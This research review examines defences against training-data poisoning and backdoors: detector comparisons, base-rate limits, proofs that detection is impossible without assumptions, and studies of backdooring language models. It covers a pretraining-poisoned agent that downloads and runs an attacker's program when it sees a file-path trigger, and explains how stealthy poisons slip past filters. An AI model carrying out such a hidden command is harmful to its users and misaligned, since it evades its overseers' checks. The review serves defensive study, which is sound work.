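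Part of the protection may have come from another difference between the defended and undefended runs. In the gradient matching tests, accuracy was about four to seven percentage points lower with every defence, even Deep k-NN, which removed at most 242 images. Han and colleagues don't explain the loss. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, the attack succeeded against undefended networks 45% of the time after 200 passes through the data but only 25% after 40, and accuracy was also lower after 40 passes. If Han and colleagues trained their defended networks for less time or with different settings, that could have lowered both accuracy and the attack's success rate. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the Meta-Sift networks lost just as much accuracy and the attack often succeeded against them.

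Losing 40% of the data probably doesn't explain the result by itself either. *Witches' Brew* (2020), which introduced gradient matching, tested the attack on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, with part of the poisoned dataset removed at random. The attack succeeded in all five runs with half the data removed, and in three of five with 70% removed. Han and colleagues ran no such control on CIFAR-10, and it is unknown which poisons were effective, so their data can't show how much of the protection came from removing the effective ones.

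The two groups' results also differ for bullseye polytope on Tiny ImageNet. Yang and colleagues reported that EPIC reduced attack success from 40% to 0% in ten trials, while Han and colleagues found that it stayed at 30% in 20 trials. In Han and colleagues' tests, EPIC found 87 of the 250 poisons, again fewer than the 100 that random deletion would have caught. The difference in attack success could be due to chance. If the true success rate with EPIC were the same in both studies, all six successes would fall among Han and colleagues' 20 trials about one time in 15.

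How much accuracy a model loses with EPIC depends on the size of the training set. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) tested EPIC by training the last part of a pretrained network on 50 images per class. EPIC stopped every attack, but accuracy fell from 89% to 70–74%, and to 33% or less at the setting that uses the most medoids. Yang and colleagues had used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for the same kind of training and found no loss of accuracy.

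Deep k-NN did much worse in this smaller test. The bullseye polytope attack still succeeded 96% of the time on the same type of network that Han and colleagues used, compared with 0–20% in their tests. The poisons made up 14% of the data, or about 70 images, so they may have outvoted the 50 clean images in the target's class.

### Results vary from attack to attack

A larger comparison shows how much a check's accuracy depends on the attack. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on up to twelve backdoor attacks, mostly with 1% or 5% of the data poisoned. (This is a different group from EPIC's designers.) The table shows five of the detectors.

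| Detector | Average recall, CIFAR-10 | Lowest recall, CIFAR-10 | Average false-positive rate, CIFAR-10 | Average recall, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | 86% | 38% | 3.1% | 66% |
| Confusion Training | 80% | 0% | 2.8% | 87% |
| Activation gradients | 71% | 0% | 4.1% | 64% |
| FLARE | 41% | 0% | 10.3% | 33% |
| SCR | 99.7% | 98.2% | 2.0% | 99.8% |

Each of the eight older detectors had recall below 80% on at least one attack in every dataset. SPECTRE did fairly well on CIFAR-10, but the test supplied the poisoned class and the number of poisons. The activation-gradient method, for which Yuan and colleagues reported 97% average recall on CIFAR-10, found none of the poisons in three of the four clean-label attacks in this test. The two studies used different mixes of attacks, and Yuan and colleagues generally used more poison.

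SCR is Yang, Huang and colleagues' own method. It approximates each suspect image's representation as a weighted average of the representations of clean images from the same class, then looks for a common direction in what is left over. It checks individual images only in classes where the shift in this direction is unusually strong, and on unpoisoned data it flagged nothing. Without this restriction, the average false-positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%. Even with it, slightly more than half of the images flagged in a CIFAR-10 attack with 1% poison were clean, because SCR found every poison but had a false-positive rate of 1.1%.

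As a control, Yang, Huang and colleagues also deleted as many images from each class as SCR had removed, but chose them at random. Average attack success was then between 60% and 94%, depending on the dataset, compared with below 1% with SCR.

How well a check appears to work also depends on the measure. *RPP* (2026) reports that activation clustering found 98% of the poisoned examples from BadNets, a simple backdoor attack, but 9% of those from Narcissus, where it also flagged 27% of the clean examples. Yet in Han and colleagues' test, it reduced Narcissus's success rate to 4%. The studies may have used different settings, but a check can also stop an attack without finding most of the poisoned examples.

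### Can people supply reliable clean examples?

By default, SCR needs 30 clean images per class, or 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. The defender must get them from a trusted source or have people inspect the data. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how well people spot poisoned images. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and gave each set to three professional inspectors. Each set contained 100 poisons from a different attack.

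The inspectors missed 8% of the poisons in an attack that changed only the labels, and an average of 11% in the ten attacks that changed both images and labels. In the five attacks that changed images but left the labels correct, they missed over 86%. Someone marking 10% of the images at random would have missed about 90%.

The inspectors also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images. At that rate, an inspector checking a set with clean labels would flag about 82 clean images and at most 14 poisoned ones. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and Zeng and colleagues say the effect of higher resolution needs further study.

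Even a few missed poisons can do serious damage if they end up among the trusted examples. Zeng and colleagues put known poisons into the reference sets of five defences.

| Defence | Purpose | Poisons in reference set | Measure | Clean set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Flag poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Poisons detected | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | Flag backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.628 |
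| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 13% | 82% |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 19% | 63% |
| MW-Net | Train despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91% | 82% |

The results in the table don't fully support Zeng and colleagues' claim, which Han and colleagues repeat, that all five defences fail badly with less than 1% contamination. The detector failed with a single poison, but with 20% contamination MW-Net was 70% accurate, which was still better than no defence.

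Meta-Sift selects clean data by searching for a split where a model trained on one part makes large errors on the other, since a model trained only on clean data should predict poisoned examples badly. The sets it selected contained no poisons under a wide range of attacks. SAGE needs far fewer verified examples, so an expert can spend longer on each, but it still depends on the expert being right.

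### Searching for 250 poisons among 100 million documents

In most of the tests above, at least 1% of the examples were poisoned. An attacker may need a far smaller share of a very large dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models of very different sizes, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

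Suppose that a dataset has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and that a check has 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags

- 0.99 × 250 ≈ 248 poisons
- 0.001 × 99,999,750 ≈ 100,000 clean documents

The check's precision is 248/100,248, or about 0.25%, so roughly one flagged document in 400 is poisoned. Judging the check by its error rates alone ignores how rare poisoned documents are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out that ROC summaries, such as AUROC, don't change with rarity the way precision does, so a check with an excellent AUROC can still have very low precision.

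Low precision matters less if the defender discards everything flagged. That removes only 0.1% of the data and leaves two or three poisons, probably too few for the attack to work. If someone has to investigate the flagged documents instead, reading 100,000 of them at one minute each would take about 1,700 hours, and judging by the human trial, readers might still not recognise a clean-label poison.

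The defender couldn't detect an attack from the number of flagged documents either. Even if the defender knew the false-positive rate exactly and errors were independent, the number of false alarms would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 316. The poisons add only 248 flags, which is less than one standard deviation.

Real false-positive rates are often much higher than 0.1%. In the two clean CIFAR-10 runs where Tamang's clustering check raised false alarms, the rates were 3.0% and 3.5%. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned images that removed 5% to 10% of clean data when it came from a single source and 20% when it came from a mixture of sources. On 100 million documents, a 3% rate would produce three million false alarms. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be about 2.5 in a million.

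A second check could help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same recall and false-positive rate, it would leave about 245 poisoned and 100 clean documents flagged, raising precision to 71%. But the two checks may well make the same mistakes, since both can flag a document that is unusual but clean. In the *TraceGuard* tests, some clean examples scored high on several features, so requiring the features to agree did not eliminate false alarms.

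Rarity also makes it harder to find the verified poisons that SAGE needs. When 1% of the data is poisoned, an expert who picks examples at random has to examine about 200 to find two poisons. With 250 poisons among 100 million documents, the expert would have to examine about 800,000.

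## Why can stealthy poison escape statistical checks?

A check can miss even common poisons if they aren't unusual in the way it measures. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no measure can work on every dataset and against every attack.

### A trigger is one more feature

In their argument, a feature is any property that an example either has or lacks, such as cat ears in a photograph. Networks learn to use whatever features predict the label. A trigger is also a feature, since only some training examples contain it, and networks learn to use it because it predicts the label the attacker chose.

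Clean data also contain features that work like triggers. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can be enough to make a network give it that label. By most definitions, this makes the tennis ball a trigger, even though nobody poisoned the dataset. Earlier research found a similar effect in CIFAR-10, also unpoisoned, where antlers make networks more likely to classify any picture as a deer.

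Khaddaj and colleagues also planted a backdoor that resembles a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on the modified dataset were more likely to predict "cat" when a test image contained a hat. Yet each altered photograph was a reasonable training example, because it still showed a cat and was labelled "cat".

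Suppose an honest collector happened to gather exactly the pictures an attacker would have planted. The two datasets would be identical, so any statistical check would give the same result for both and be wrong about one of them. To tell them apart, a defender needs something from outside the data, such as an assumption about how often cats wear hats or which kinds of trigger attackers prefer.

The experiment is less convincing than the argument, because the pasted hats were only somewhat realistic and a check for signs of photo editing might have found them. But the argument would apply equally to real photographs of cats in hats.

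### What each kind of check assumes

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumption each one makes.

| Defence | Assumption | What violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral check, SPECTRE, activation clustering | Poisoned and clean examples have separate representations | Poisons whose representations mix with clean ones |
| Neural Cleanse | The trigger is small | A large trigger that looks natural, such as a hat |
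| Inverse self-paced learning | Training on poisons doesn't improve accuracy on clean examples | Clean-label poisons, which can also teach the class correctly |
| Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) | Features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy | Useful features that only a few examples contain |

An adaptive attacker who knows that a check relies on poisoned and clean data having separate representations can violate that assumption. A false assumption lowers DPA's accuracy, whereas with the other defences the defender may keep the poisons and believe the data are clean. Gradient checks also rely on assumptions. EPIC, for example, assumes that effective poisons have isolated gradients.

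### How much does the argument rule out?

The argument rules out a universal check, but a check can still work wherever its assumption is true. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proved a formal version of this argument. In the proof, the defender has the whole training set and knows the exact probability of every possible clean example, which is far more than any real defender knows. The defender only has to say whether the dataset contains a backdoor, not find the poisoned examples.

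The defender doesn't know how the attacker chooses poisons, only that their distribution differs from the clean one by a total variation distance of at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and backdoor on which it does no better than a coin toss. If there are A possible examples, a detector can keep its error rate to α in every case only if the training set has at least roughly this many examples:

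N ≈ √(βA × ln(1/(2α)))

If β is 0.1 and the permitted error rate is 5%, then for a survey of four questions with ten possible answers each, A is 10,000 and the minimum is just under 50 records. For 20 such questions, the minimum is about 4.8 billion records. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, the minimum has about 3,700 digits.

A simple case shows why the number grows so fast. Suppose that possible clean examples are all equally likely and that an attacker draws poisons only from a secret tenth of them. Each poison is then an ordinary example. The defender could notice that some examples appear too often, but only if the training set is large enough to contain repeats, which it never is when the number of possible examples is enormous.

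This limit disappears when β is 0, that is, when clean data could never contain any of the poisons. It is also a worst case over all possible clean distributions, including many that look nothing like real photographs. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection works in specific settings, and conclude that a detector needs some explicit or implicit knowledge of the attacker. They also criticise published tests for rarely reporting how often a method raises an alarm when there is no backdoor.

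*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves a similar result for records of a machine's behaviour, which engineers can use to design a controller without first modelling the machine. Suppose two sensors on a boiler have stored readings of 80 degrees and 40 degrees. The second sensor may sit in a cooler place, or it may have read 80 before an attacker with access to its stored readings halved them. The stored data are the same in both cases, so no detector that uses only the data can distinguish them, even if it is known that the attacker altered at most one sensor's records.

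Detection can become possible again under extra assumptions, such as that the attacker left a long stretch of data untouched. Shinohara and colleagues instead assume that the operator has protected some of the stored readings and that the live readings are genuine. If the protected readings reveal enough about the machine's state and the live inputs vary enough, the operator can reconstruct part of the original data exactly.

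### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues looked for one closely tied to the attack's success. They assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data.

To define strength, they use the model's margin on an example, which is the score for the example's label minus the highest score for any other label. Let g(k) be the average margin on examples that have a certain feature, when the model has trained on exactly k other examples with that feature. The strength of the feature at k is the gain from one more such example:

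s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because each extra photograph helps the model recognise it, while grass is a weak one. A backdoor can't work unless the poisons raise the average margin in favour of the attacker's label. Suppose this margin is −6 with no poisons and +4 with 500. The average gain is 10/500, or 0.02 per poison, so the trigger's strength must reach at least 0.02 somewhere between 0 and 500 poisons.

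The actual assumption is stricter. The trigger must be stronger than every other feature with the same number of examples, at one particular value of k, which depends on how the defender measures strength. Khaddaj and colleagues measured strength as follows.

1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the dataset.
2. For each example z, give every training example a weight, chosen so that adding up the weights of the examples in a subset predicts the margin on z of a network trained on that subset.
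3. Put all the weights in a table. Examples with the same trigger raise one another's margins, so together they form a block of the table with a large sum.
4. Search for the block with the largest sum, trying several sizes and 1,000 random starting points for each.
5. Score each example by how often it appears in the blocks found, with more weight for smaller blocks, and remove the top 10%.

They proved that the best block contains exactly the poisons if the weights predict the margins well and the trigger is sufficiently stronger than any other feature. But finding that block is computationally hard. A commercial solver took several days on even a simplified version of the problem, so they used a faster search that may not find the best block.

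The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images with the trigger added, for eight attacks. Without a backdoor, accuracy should be about 86%. Inverse self-paced learning is the older method from the table of assumptions.

| Attack | Poison | No defence | Spectral check | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mislabelled | 1.5% | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| 2. Mislabelled | 5% | 13% | 14% | 86% | 83% |
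| 3. Mislabelled | 1.5% | 50% | 78% | 86% | 84% |
| 4. Mislabelled | 5% | 11% | 13% | 85% | 84% |
| 5. Clean-label | 1.5% | 76% | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| 6. Clean-label | 5% | 42% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| 7. Clean-label, weaker version | 5% | 72% | 83% | 82% | 84% |
| 8. Clean-label, weaker version | 10% | 52% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

Only the strongest-feature method restored accuracy to at least 83% in all eight cases. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better on the first six attacks but left much of the eighth in place. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for the strongest-feature method.

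The assumption initially failed for attack 2. Khaddaj and colleagues tested it by checking how well estimated strength separated the poisons from the clean images. The AUROC was at least 0.97 for the other seven attacks but only 0.61 for attack 2. They had trained each network on half the data, which included about 1,250 of the attack's 2,500 poisons, enough for the network to learn the trigger fully. One more poison then made no difference to the margin, so the measured strength was close to zero. When they trained the networks on 30% of the data, the AUROC rose to 0.99. The table's figure for attack 2 comes from this second attempt, in which they also removed 20% of the data instead of 10%.

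They discovered the problem because they knew which images were poisons. A defender wouldn't know that, and the amount of poison doesn't reliably predict the problem, because attack 4 also used 5% and didn't cause it. Trying several subset sizes would mean training another 100,000 networks for each one.

A deeper problem is that even a clean dataset has a strongest feature. The method would remove a tenth of a clean dataset, probably including many examples of that feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would itself make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to prefer removing the planted one. This is reasonable if the defender wants to remove anything an attacker could exploit, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a supplier has tampered with the data. A backdoor can also do harm without being the strongest feature.

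### Outlier checks that failed in tests

Outlier checks have failed on images, text and tables of numbers. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) tested the spectral check on correctly labelled poisons with no visible trigger. For each of ten pairs of ImageNet classes, they added 100 poisons to 800 clean images of one class. They applied the check directly to the poisoned class, and it removed the 135 highest-scoring images.

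In eight of the ten pairs, all 135 images that the check removed were clean. In the other two, it caught 55 and 8 poisons. Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisons each time, so bad luck can't explain finding none in eight pairs. The poisons must have been less unusual than typical clean images along the direction that the check examined.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five filters, including the distance, slab and nearest-neighbour filters, against poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The filters failed to protect two text classifiers, as error rose from 3% to 24% for one that detected spam and from 12% to 29% for one that classified film reviews. Existing attacks that didn't take the filters into account had all failed, so testing only those attacks would have made the filters look much more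 effective than they are. The nearest-neighbour filter and one based on singular values added almost no protection.

The outcome depended heavily on the data. When the classifier had to tell dogs from fish, the attack raised its error from 1% to 8%, but it had no appreciable effect on handwritten digits, as Steinhardt and colleagues' certificates had predicted. Koh and colleagues' results also show only what an attacker could do with extensive knowledge, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure.

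Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, studied models that predict a number, such as a house price or the interest rate on a loan. They used four datasets, each with 253 to 9,868 training records, and poisoned up to 45% of the records. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not which defence was in use. A setting from 0 to 1 controlled how much the attack favoured damage over stealth.

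At a setting of 1, where the attack ignored stealth, some defences helped only when poisons made up less than about 15% of the data. Above that, they made the predictions worse. At 0.1, the stealthiest setting, most defences gave a larger error than no defence. Tests on small neural networks gave similar results.

Some of this harm may come from how Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set the defences. Because they tested up to 45% poison, they set the discard quota at 40% of the records for the defences that need one. If only 5% of the records are poisoned, a defence with that quota discards at least seven clean records for every poisoned one. A smaller quota might have done less harm at low levels of poison.

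The quota doesn't explain every failure. The TRIM defence repeatedly fits the model to the records with the smallest errors. In an artificial example, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned records, but it still began to miss some when they reached about 24% of the data. The researchers suspect that the poisoned records had pulled the fitted line so far towards themselves that clean records had equally large errors.

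The proposed remedy, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian linear model, which gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction. Poisons that don't follow the clean pattern widen this range. BayesClean removes records that lie too far from the prediction relative to the range, so it needs neither a quota nor trusted data. In the artificial example, it still worked at 30% poison. On the real datasets, it was competitive at low levels of poison and beat most other defences above about 20% to 30%, even against stealthy attacks.

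In the tests, BayesClean removed records more than half a standard deviation from the prediction. If errors follow a bell curve, only about 38% of clean records fall within that range, so BayesClean may discard a lot of good data when there is little or no poison. Defences also often made predictions worse when the model was a neural network.

### What does an attacker give up for stealth?

A poison that resembles clean data usually has less effect on the model. In the two-parameter film-review model, an attacker would need about 1.8 times as many clean-label Bond reviews as mislabelled ones for the same initial effect on the name's weight (0.88/0.50). In the regression tests, too, undefended models had larger errors when the attack was designed with less emphasis on stealth.

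*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) argues that this trade-off is fundamental. A few poisons can change a model's answer only if each has an unusually large influence, and that influence leaves a trace. The evidence comes from poisoned passages that a language model looks up while answering, not from training data. The paper also warns that finding the trace may take too much computation. An attacker may instead be able to use more poisons with less influence each. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues expect this when many devices that supply data share the same weakness.

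Studies disagree on how much stealth weakens an attack. In Khaddaj and colleagues' tests, correct labels made the attack much weaker. With 5% poison, the mislabelled attacks reduced accuracy on images with the trigger to 11% and 13%, while the clean-label attacks reduced it only to 42% and 72%. Saha and colleagues found almost no loss of strength when they compared their hidden-trigger poisons with mislabelled images that showed the trigger openly. The table gives accuracy on test images with the trigger, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

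| Poisons | Visible trigger, wrong label | Hidden trigger, correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.5% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 42.4% | 43.7% |
| 200 | 27.0% | 30.0% |
| 400 | 22.3% | 21.4% |

The differences are small compared with the variation of about 15 percentage points between pairs of classes. But Saha and colleagues trained only the last layer of a ready-made network, so the representations couldn't change. When they retrained the last three layers in a further test, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 50% to 65%. Attackers may therefore have to give up more effectiveness for stealth when the defender retrains more of the network.

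How stealthy a poison is also depends on whether a person or a statistical check is looking for it. Correct labels make poisons harder for a person to spot, but in Khaddaj and colleagues' tests the spectral check did better against correctly labelled poisons. It restored accuracy to 85% or 86% in attacks 5 and 6, which had correct labels, but left it at 14% or less in attacks 2 and 4, which had incorrect ones.

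*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) notes that there is no standard measure of stealth and proposes a rough scale. Level 0 poisoning changes the number of examples, level 1 changes how common one feature is, and level 2 changes how often two features occur together while leaving each one as common as before. A defender with 1,000 yes-or-no features can check 1,000 individual rates, but there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The work of checking every combination grows exponentially with the number of features, even if the defender knows what the clean rates should be.

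### When is filtering possible?

Some learning problems leave no room for a backdoor. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) measure the room a problem leaves by what they call memorization capacity. This is the number of separate groups of unusual inputs that a model could label in any way while still classifying all ordinary data correctly.

In the film-review model, suppose no ordinary review mentions Bond. Then x₂ is always 0 for ordinary reviews, and the weight on the name can take any value without changing how the model classifies them. An attacker can use this weight for a backdoor. If ordinary reviews instead cover every combination of tone and mentions of Bond, any change in the balance between the two weights makes the model misclassify some of them, so the memorization capacity is zero.

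Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor is possible if this capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker, and impossible if it is zero. They also showed that the number of poisons needed depends on the model's complexity and not on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share can shrink toward zero as the dataset grows.

The result applies to two-class tasks with mislabelled poisons, and to learners that find a rule with no errors on the training data. Within those limits, it suggests that a model more flexible than its task requires is more vulnerable to poisoning. In one example, the inputs are points on a line and the true label changes twice. A learner that allows up to 12 changes has a memorization capacity of at least five. Large neural networks can fit almost any labels, so their capacity is presumably far above zero.

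Manoj and Blum showed how a defender can detect a backdoor under certain conditions, even when the learning problem makes one possible. The defender must know which alterations an attacker might use as triggers, and none of these may change an example's true label. The defender then looks for the model with the lowest training error when each example receives whichever of these alterations is worst for that model.

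Suppose the poisons are spam emails with a trigger, labelled "not spam". The model has to call ordinary spam "spam" even after someone adds the trigger, but also call the poisons "not spam". It can't do both, so with enough poisons the training error stays high, and the defender can reject the dataset. If the error is low, the model is resistant to all the permitted triggers, given enough data. In a test on handwritten digits, this error rose with the share of poison.

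They also proved that filtering out poisons and learning a backdoor-resistant model are nearly equivalent. If poisons make up at most a third of the data, a filter leads to a resistant model when it keeps almost all the clean examples and removes enough poisons to make the worst-case error low. Conversely, a learning method that tolerates poison in up to a third of the data can be used to build a filter for datasets with up to a sixth. Under these assumptions, a defender can't avoid the difficulty of filtering by training more robustly instead.

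This is consistent with the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues, because the list of possible triggers is the kind of outside knowledge that their argument requires. Even with that list, finding the model with the lowest worst-case error can take too much computation. Manoj and Blum suggest that the most important open problem may be finding tasks for which both this training and the filtering are efficient.

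## Do the checks work for large language models?

Most of the tests so far used labelled photographs or small sets of questions and answers. A large language model learns mainly during pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, developers then turn it into an assistant using smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. An attacker can poison either stage, but pretraining data is much harder to check.

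### What changes with web text

The spectral check, SPECTRE and activation clustering group examples by class label, and pretraining text has no class labels. A defender could treat the whole collection as one class, but recipes, court rulings and computer code differ so much that their natural variation could easily hide a small amount of poison. GraCeFul and GradSentry need no classes, but their designers tested them only on a few thousand fine-tuning examples at a time.

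The collections are also enormous. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. At an average of 1,680 tokens per document, that is about 155 million documents. A full gradient for one document, at two bytes per parameter, takes up 26 gigabytes, so storing one for every document would require about four million terabytes. Compressed gradients are more practical. At the speed Reddy and colleagues reached with eight processors, 155 million examples would take about a week. Longer documents or a larger model would take more time, but the computation required doesn't by itself rule out approximate methods.

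Unusual text is harder to deal with because the web is full of part numbers, server logs, garbled scans and pages that switch language halfway through. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* warns that real data contain so many anomalies that looking for improbable tokens may produce false alarms.

### 250 documents at two model sizes

That study, from October 2025, is also the main evidence on how few poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a language model. The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by the output's perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The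 attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 regardless of how much clean text the model had trained on.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of the training text and what that means for an outlier check. As before, σ is the standard deviation of the clean representations, and the calculations treat the whole collection as one class.

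| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Distance that guarantees separation by the spectral check | 414σ | 1,930σ |
| Variance added by poisons 11σ away | 0.004σ² | 0.0002σ² |
| Cut-off that 250 clean documents exceed, in one known direction | 4.0σ | 4.7σ |

The third row uses the condition from Tran and colleagues' proof, and closer poisons might still stand out. The fourth row shows the more serious problem. At 5% poison, the figure in that row was 5.7σ². In the larger model's data, the poisons add only 0.02% to the variance, so the direction of greatest variation would be unrelated to them.

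The last row assumes that the defender knows which direction to examine and that clean scores follow a bell curve. If every poisoned document scored beyond the cut-off, half the flagged documents would be poisoned. The cut-off hardly rises as poisoned documents get rarer, so the main difficulty is finding the direction. Real text probably has many more extreme values than a bell curve, which would raise the cut-off.

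The study measured how much poisoned data it takes to corrupt a model. It didn't test any filter, so it doesn't show how much of that data would get through a developer's cleaning. An ordinary quality filter might well have removed the poisoned documents, because they contained hundreds of random tokens in a row.

The backdoors were also fragile in some tests. The researchers planted a different one, which switched the output from English to German, in the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia and in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then trained both models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia it fell almost to zero. But the examples targeted exactly the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor might not think to include them.

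### A backdoor that survives clean post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more harmful backdoor could survive a full training process. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by typing commands on a computer. This post-training consisted of imitating good answers, then learning from preferences between answers, and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They counted the attack as successful if the agent issued a command to download and run the attacker's program.

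The two triggers were a rare string of symbols inside text that the agent had to read and an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. The table gives results for the more effective of two kinds of poison, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | Success in at least one of 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
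| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

In the headline figure of 92.7%, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 sampled responses contains the malicious command. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. For a single response, the figure is about half. The two columns show that some prompts are much more susceptible than others. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, 44% of them would succeed at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did.

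Success rose with model size for both triggers, but it varied a lot between training runs. With the file path trigger, success in the three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24% to 84%. Only three model sizes were tested, all small by current standards, so the results are a weak basis for predicting what would happen in the largest models.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. Without the trigger, the finished agents issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of responses.

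Hu and colleagues didn't test any data filter either. They expect filtering to be difficult because the file path is normal in a technical document and because the more effective kind of poison was the less conspicuous one. With the more conspicuous kind, the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on only 3.2% of file-path prompts in 32 attempts. Giving a filter fewer features to match therefore didn't weaken this attack.

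### Eleven defences against a planted preference

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on fine-tuning datasets. Each dataset paired ordinary requests with brief answers and appeared to teach a model only to be concise, but models trained on it also favoured one of four subjects: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The attack success rate was the share of about 50 questions, such as which country the model likes best, that the model answered with the planted subject. With no defence, this rate averaged 51% across four models and the four subjects, compared with 0.25% after training on clean data.

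The study counts 11 defences, although one of them is a control that deletes a tenth of the examples at random. The others were:

- two word filters, which remove examples containing words that are unusually common compared with a reference dataset
- two language-model judges, which read each example and decide whether to remove it
- a paraphraser, which rewrites every answer
- the spectral check, activation clustering, SPECTRE and isolation forest, an older method that scores examples by how easily random splits of the data separate them from the rest
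- a classifier trained to recognise the poison

Three of these defences had information that no real defender would have. One of the word filters used a clean version of the same dataset as its reference, one of the judges received a full description of the attack, including its target, and the classifier was trained on actual poisons for all four subjects. The table gives attack success rates for GPT-4.1 Mini, the only model that Draganov and colleagues tested with every defence.

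| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Random deletion of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word filter | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word filter, clean reference | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Judge, fully informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
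| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Spectral check | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Each figure comes from one training run and about 50 questions, so chance in the answers alone gives a standard error of up to seven percentage points. Random deletion lowered the UK figure by ten points, about as much as most of the real defences did. Only paraphrasing and the classifier had a clear effect, and only the classifier stopped an attack completely, for one subject out of four. But the classifier chose correctly among the five kinds of data (clean and four kinds of poison) only 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Averaged over all four models, the attack success rate was 36% after paraphrasing and 48% with the fully informed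 judge.

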